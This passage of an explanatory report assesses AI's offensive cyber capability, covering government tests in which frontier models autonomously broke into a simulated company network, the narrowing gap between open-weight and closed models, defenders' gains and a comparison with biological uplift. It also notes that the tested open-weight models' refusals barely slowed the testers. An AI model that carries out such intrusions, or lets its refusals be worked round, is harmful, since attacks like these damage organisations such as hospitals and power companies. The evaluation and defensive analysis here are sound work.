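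The autumn attacks mostly relied on cheap models. The most capable models can do considerably more, as the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found in the December test that supported OpenAI's "Critical" rating for GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), the designers planted no weaknesses in the simulated company network for the models to find.

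*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra broke into the network in all 12 of its runs. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, while GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and cost $429. No model had completed an easier test, which imitated a small and weakly defended company, until April.

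Besides the disabled safeguards, the absence of defenders and the setup error, other conditions made the task easier than a real attack. Automated protection was running, but one standard protection was off because it worked badly in the simulation, and the software lacked the latest security fixes. Unlike most companies' networks, this one was small and used no cloud services.

AISI pointed out that the models could do better with a larger budget, better supporting software or a human directing the attack. It did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker, so strictly speaking the test was not an uplift trial.

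This still matters for uplift, because if a model can complete an attack alone, a person with unrestricted access to it does not need to be a hacker. They would gain a completely new ability, which is a much bigger change than the faster searches of the autumn. Ordinary customers do not have unrestricted access, however. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the company delayed parts of the first Astra model's development and release while it strengthened its protections.

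A separate test suggests that the models still have limits. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, reports on tests that used real software and hardware. The success rate on easy challenges rose from 14% with GPT-5.6 Sol to 63% with GPT-6 Astra. It rose from 15% to 30% on medium challenges and from 17% to 39% on hard ones. Neither model solved any challenge in the top category, "Elite". Despite the improvement, many well-built systems would presumably have withstood both models.

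### What open-weight models add

Criminals cannot count on access to the best closed models, so the abilities of open-weight models matter a lot. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared two recent Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, with older closed ones. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models released four months earlier. On a simulated attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours, it did not finish, but it got as far as a closed model released nearly seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap between open-weight and closed models had been six to ten months.

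If the gap stayed at four to seven months, a closed model released in December would have an open-weight equal between the following April and July, and defenders would have only until then to prepare. But AISI warns that its result does not show whether open-weight models will match the large jumps that closed models made from April 2026 onwards. Open-weight models might take longer to catch up, or a developer might close the gap suddenly.

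The open-weight models were also much cheaper. One long test run cost about $85 with the closed models, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek V4-Pro made less progress, so the prices are not directly comparable, but an attacker who only needs to find careless companies may not need the best model. Lower prices let attackers make more attempts, even if each attempt is no more likely to succeed.

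Refusals did little to slow the testers down. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally declined a task, and GLM-5.2 posed no serious obstacle either.

How much risk an open-weight model adds depends on what it is compared with. Compared with web search and older hacking tools, a capable one adds a lot, because it carries out the work as well as explaining it. Compared with a closed model, it may add less, since attackers get access to closed models too. The NCSC found attackers using open-weight models or illegally resold access to closed ones. If resellers could supply the same abilities to anyone who paid, withholding weights would prevent fewer attacks than it seems to. However, a company can find and close a reseller's accounts, while nobody can shut off a model that a criminal has already downloaded.

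In 2024 Kapoor, Bommasani and their co-authors knew of no attacker who had successfully used an open-weight model to find software flaws automatically. The attacks that the NCSC has described undermine the low rating these researchers gave, although their method still works. Anyone repeating the assessment today would have to change the row on evidence and reconsider whether defenders have the better tools. Open-weight models also have benefits, including for defenders. A hospital can run one on its own machines without sending patients' records to anyone, and AISI uses them for some of its safety research.

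### What defenders gain

A flaw that AI finds is dangerous only until someone fixes it. Richard Horne, head of the NCSC, said in November that large technology companies were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update, and that the developers of Linux, an operating system that runs much of the internet, had fixed more than a thousand in a month. Each fix protects everyone who installs it. In AISI's *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence*, AISI and the NCSC also recommend using AI to strengthen systems before an attack and to detect intruders.

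However, organisations still have to install the fixes. A software company may repair a flaw within a day, but a small council with one technician may take three months to install the repair. An attacker can study the fix to learn what was wrong and look for organisations that have not applied it. David Chismon, a senior technologist at the NCSC who co-wrote the November post, expects AI to help attackers more than defenders in the short term, because automated network defences are not yet reliable enough.

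The Centre nonetheless believes that ordinary good practice, such as installing updates and removing old access keys, could prevent nearly all the attacks it has seen. For example, if AI raised the number of attempts from 1,000 to 10,000 a month, but better practice cut each attempt's chance of success from 1% to 0.1%, about 10 a month would still succeed. Security experts have recommended these measures for decades, but many organisations have not adopted them. Preventable attacks can still do great damage if the victims include hospitals and power companies.

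The Centre's judgement also applies to the attacks of the autumn, in which attackers used cheap models against familiar weaknesses. It is less reassuring about a model that can break into a network with good security and no planted flaws. Soon after AISI's test, the NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) argued that progress in the leading models changes the calculation for every organisation. Good practice would presumably still help, since it slows an attack and gives human defenders time to notice. The test cannot show how much it would help, because nobody was defending AISI's network.

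### Hacking and biology compared

The evidence for treating AI as a security problem is much stronger in hacking than in biology. Agencies in two countries have described real attacks, the tools are cheap and widely available, and the best models can complete in hours an intrusion that no tested model could complete at the start of the year. In biology, the only large laboratory trial found no clear effect on whether novices could finish the work. The 2026 study of computer-based tasks shows that AI can supply knowledge, which is necessary for an attack but far from sufficient.

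Biology may still deserve as much attention, because the worst case is far worse. Suppose an attack that kills a million people has a one in 10,000 chance of happening each year, which averages out to 100 deaths a year. If AI multiplied that chance by 1.4, the average would rise to 140, an increase well within the range that the laboratory trial could not rule out. The starting figure is invented, and a different guess could change the 40 extra deaths to four or 4,000. The argument therefore supports safeguards and better trials more than it supports any particular estimate of the danger.

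A larger laboratory trial with current models could change the comparison. If it had about 300 people in each group and those with AI completed the work twice as often, there would be direct evidence of uplift in biology, where the stakes are also higher. If the two groups did equally well again, the case for restricting models on biological grounds would depend mainly on whether AI helps people who already have laboratory skills, which researchers would need to test separately.

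The case that AI gives hackers new abilities could weaken too. Researchers could have two groups of novices attack the same simulated network with active defenders, one group using an open-weight model and the other only conventional hacking tools. If similar shares of both groups got in, the rise in attacks since September would look more like a change in which tools hackers prefer than a gain in ability. Insurers' and regulators' records of losses would provide a second check. Defenders would be keeping up if AI-assisted attempts kept multiplying for a year or two while successful break-ins stayed level.
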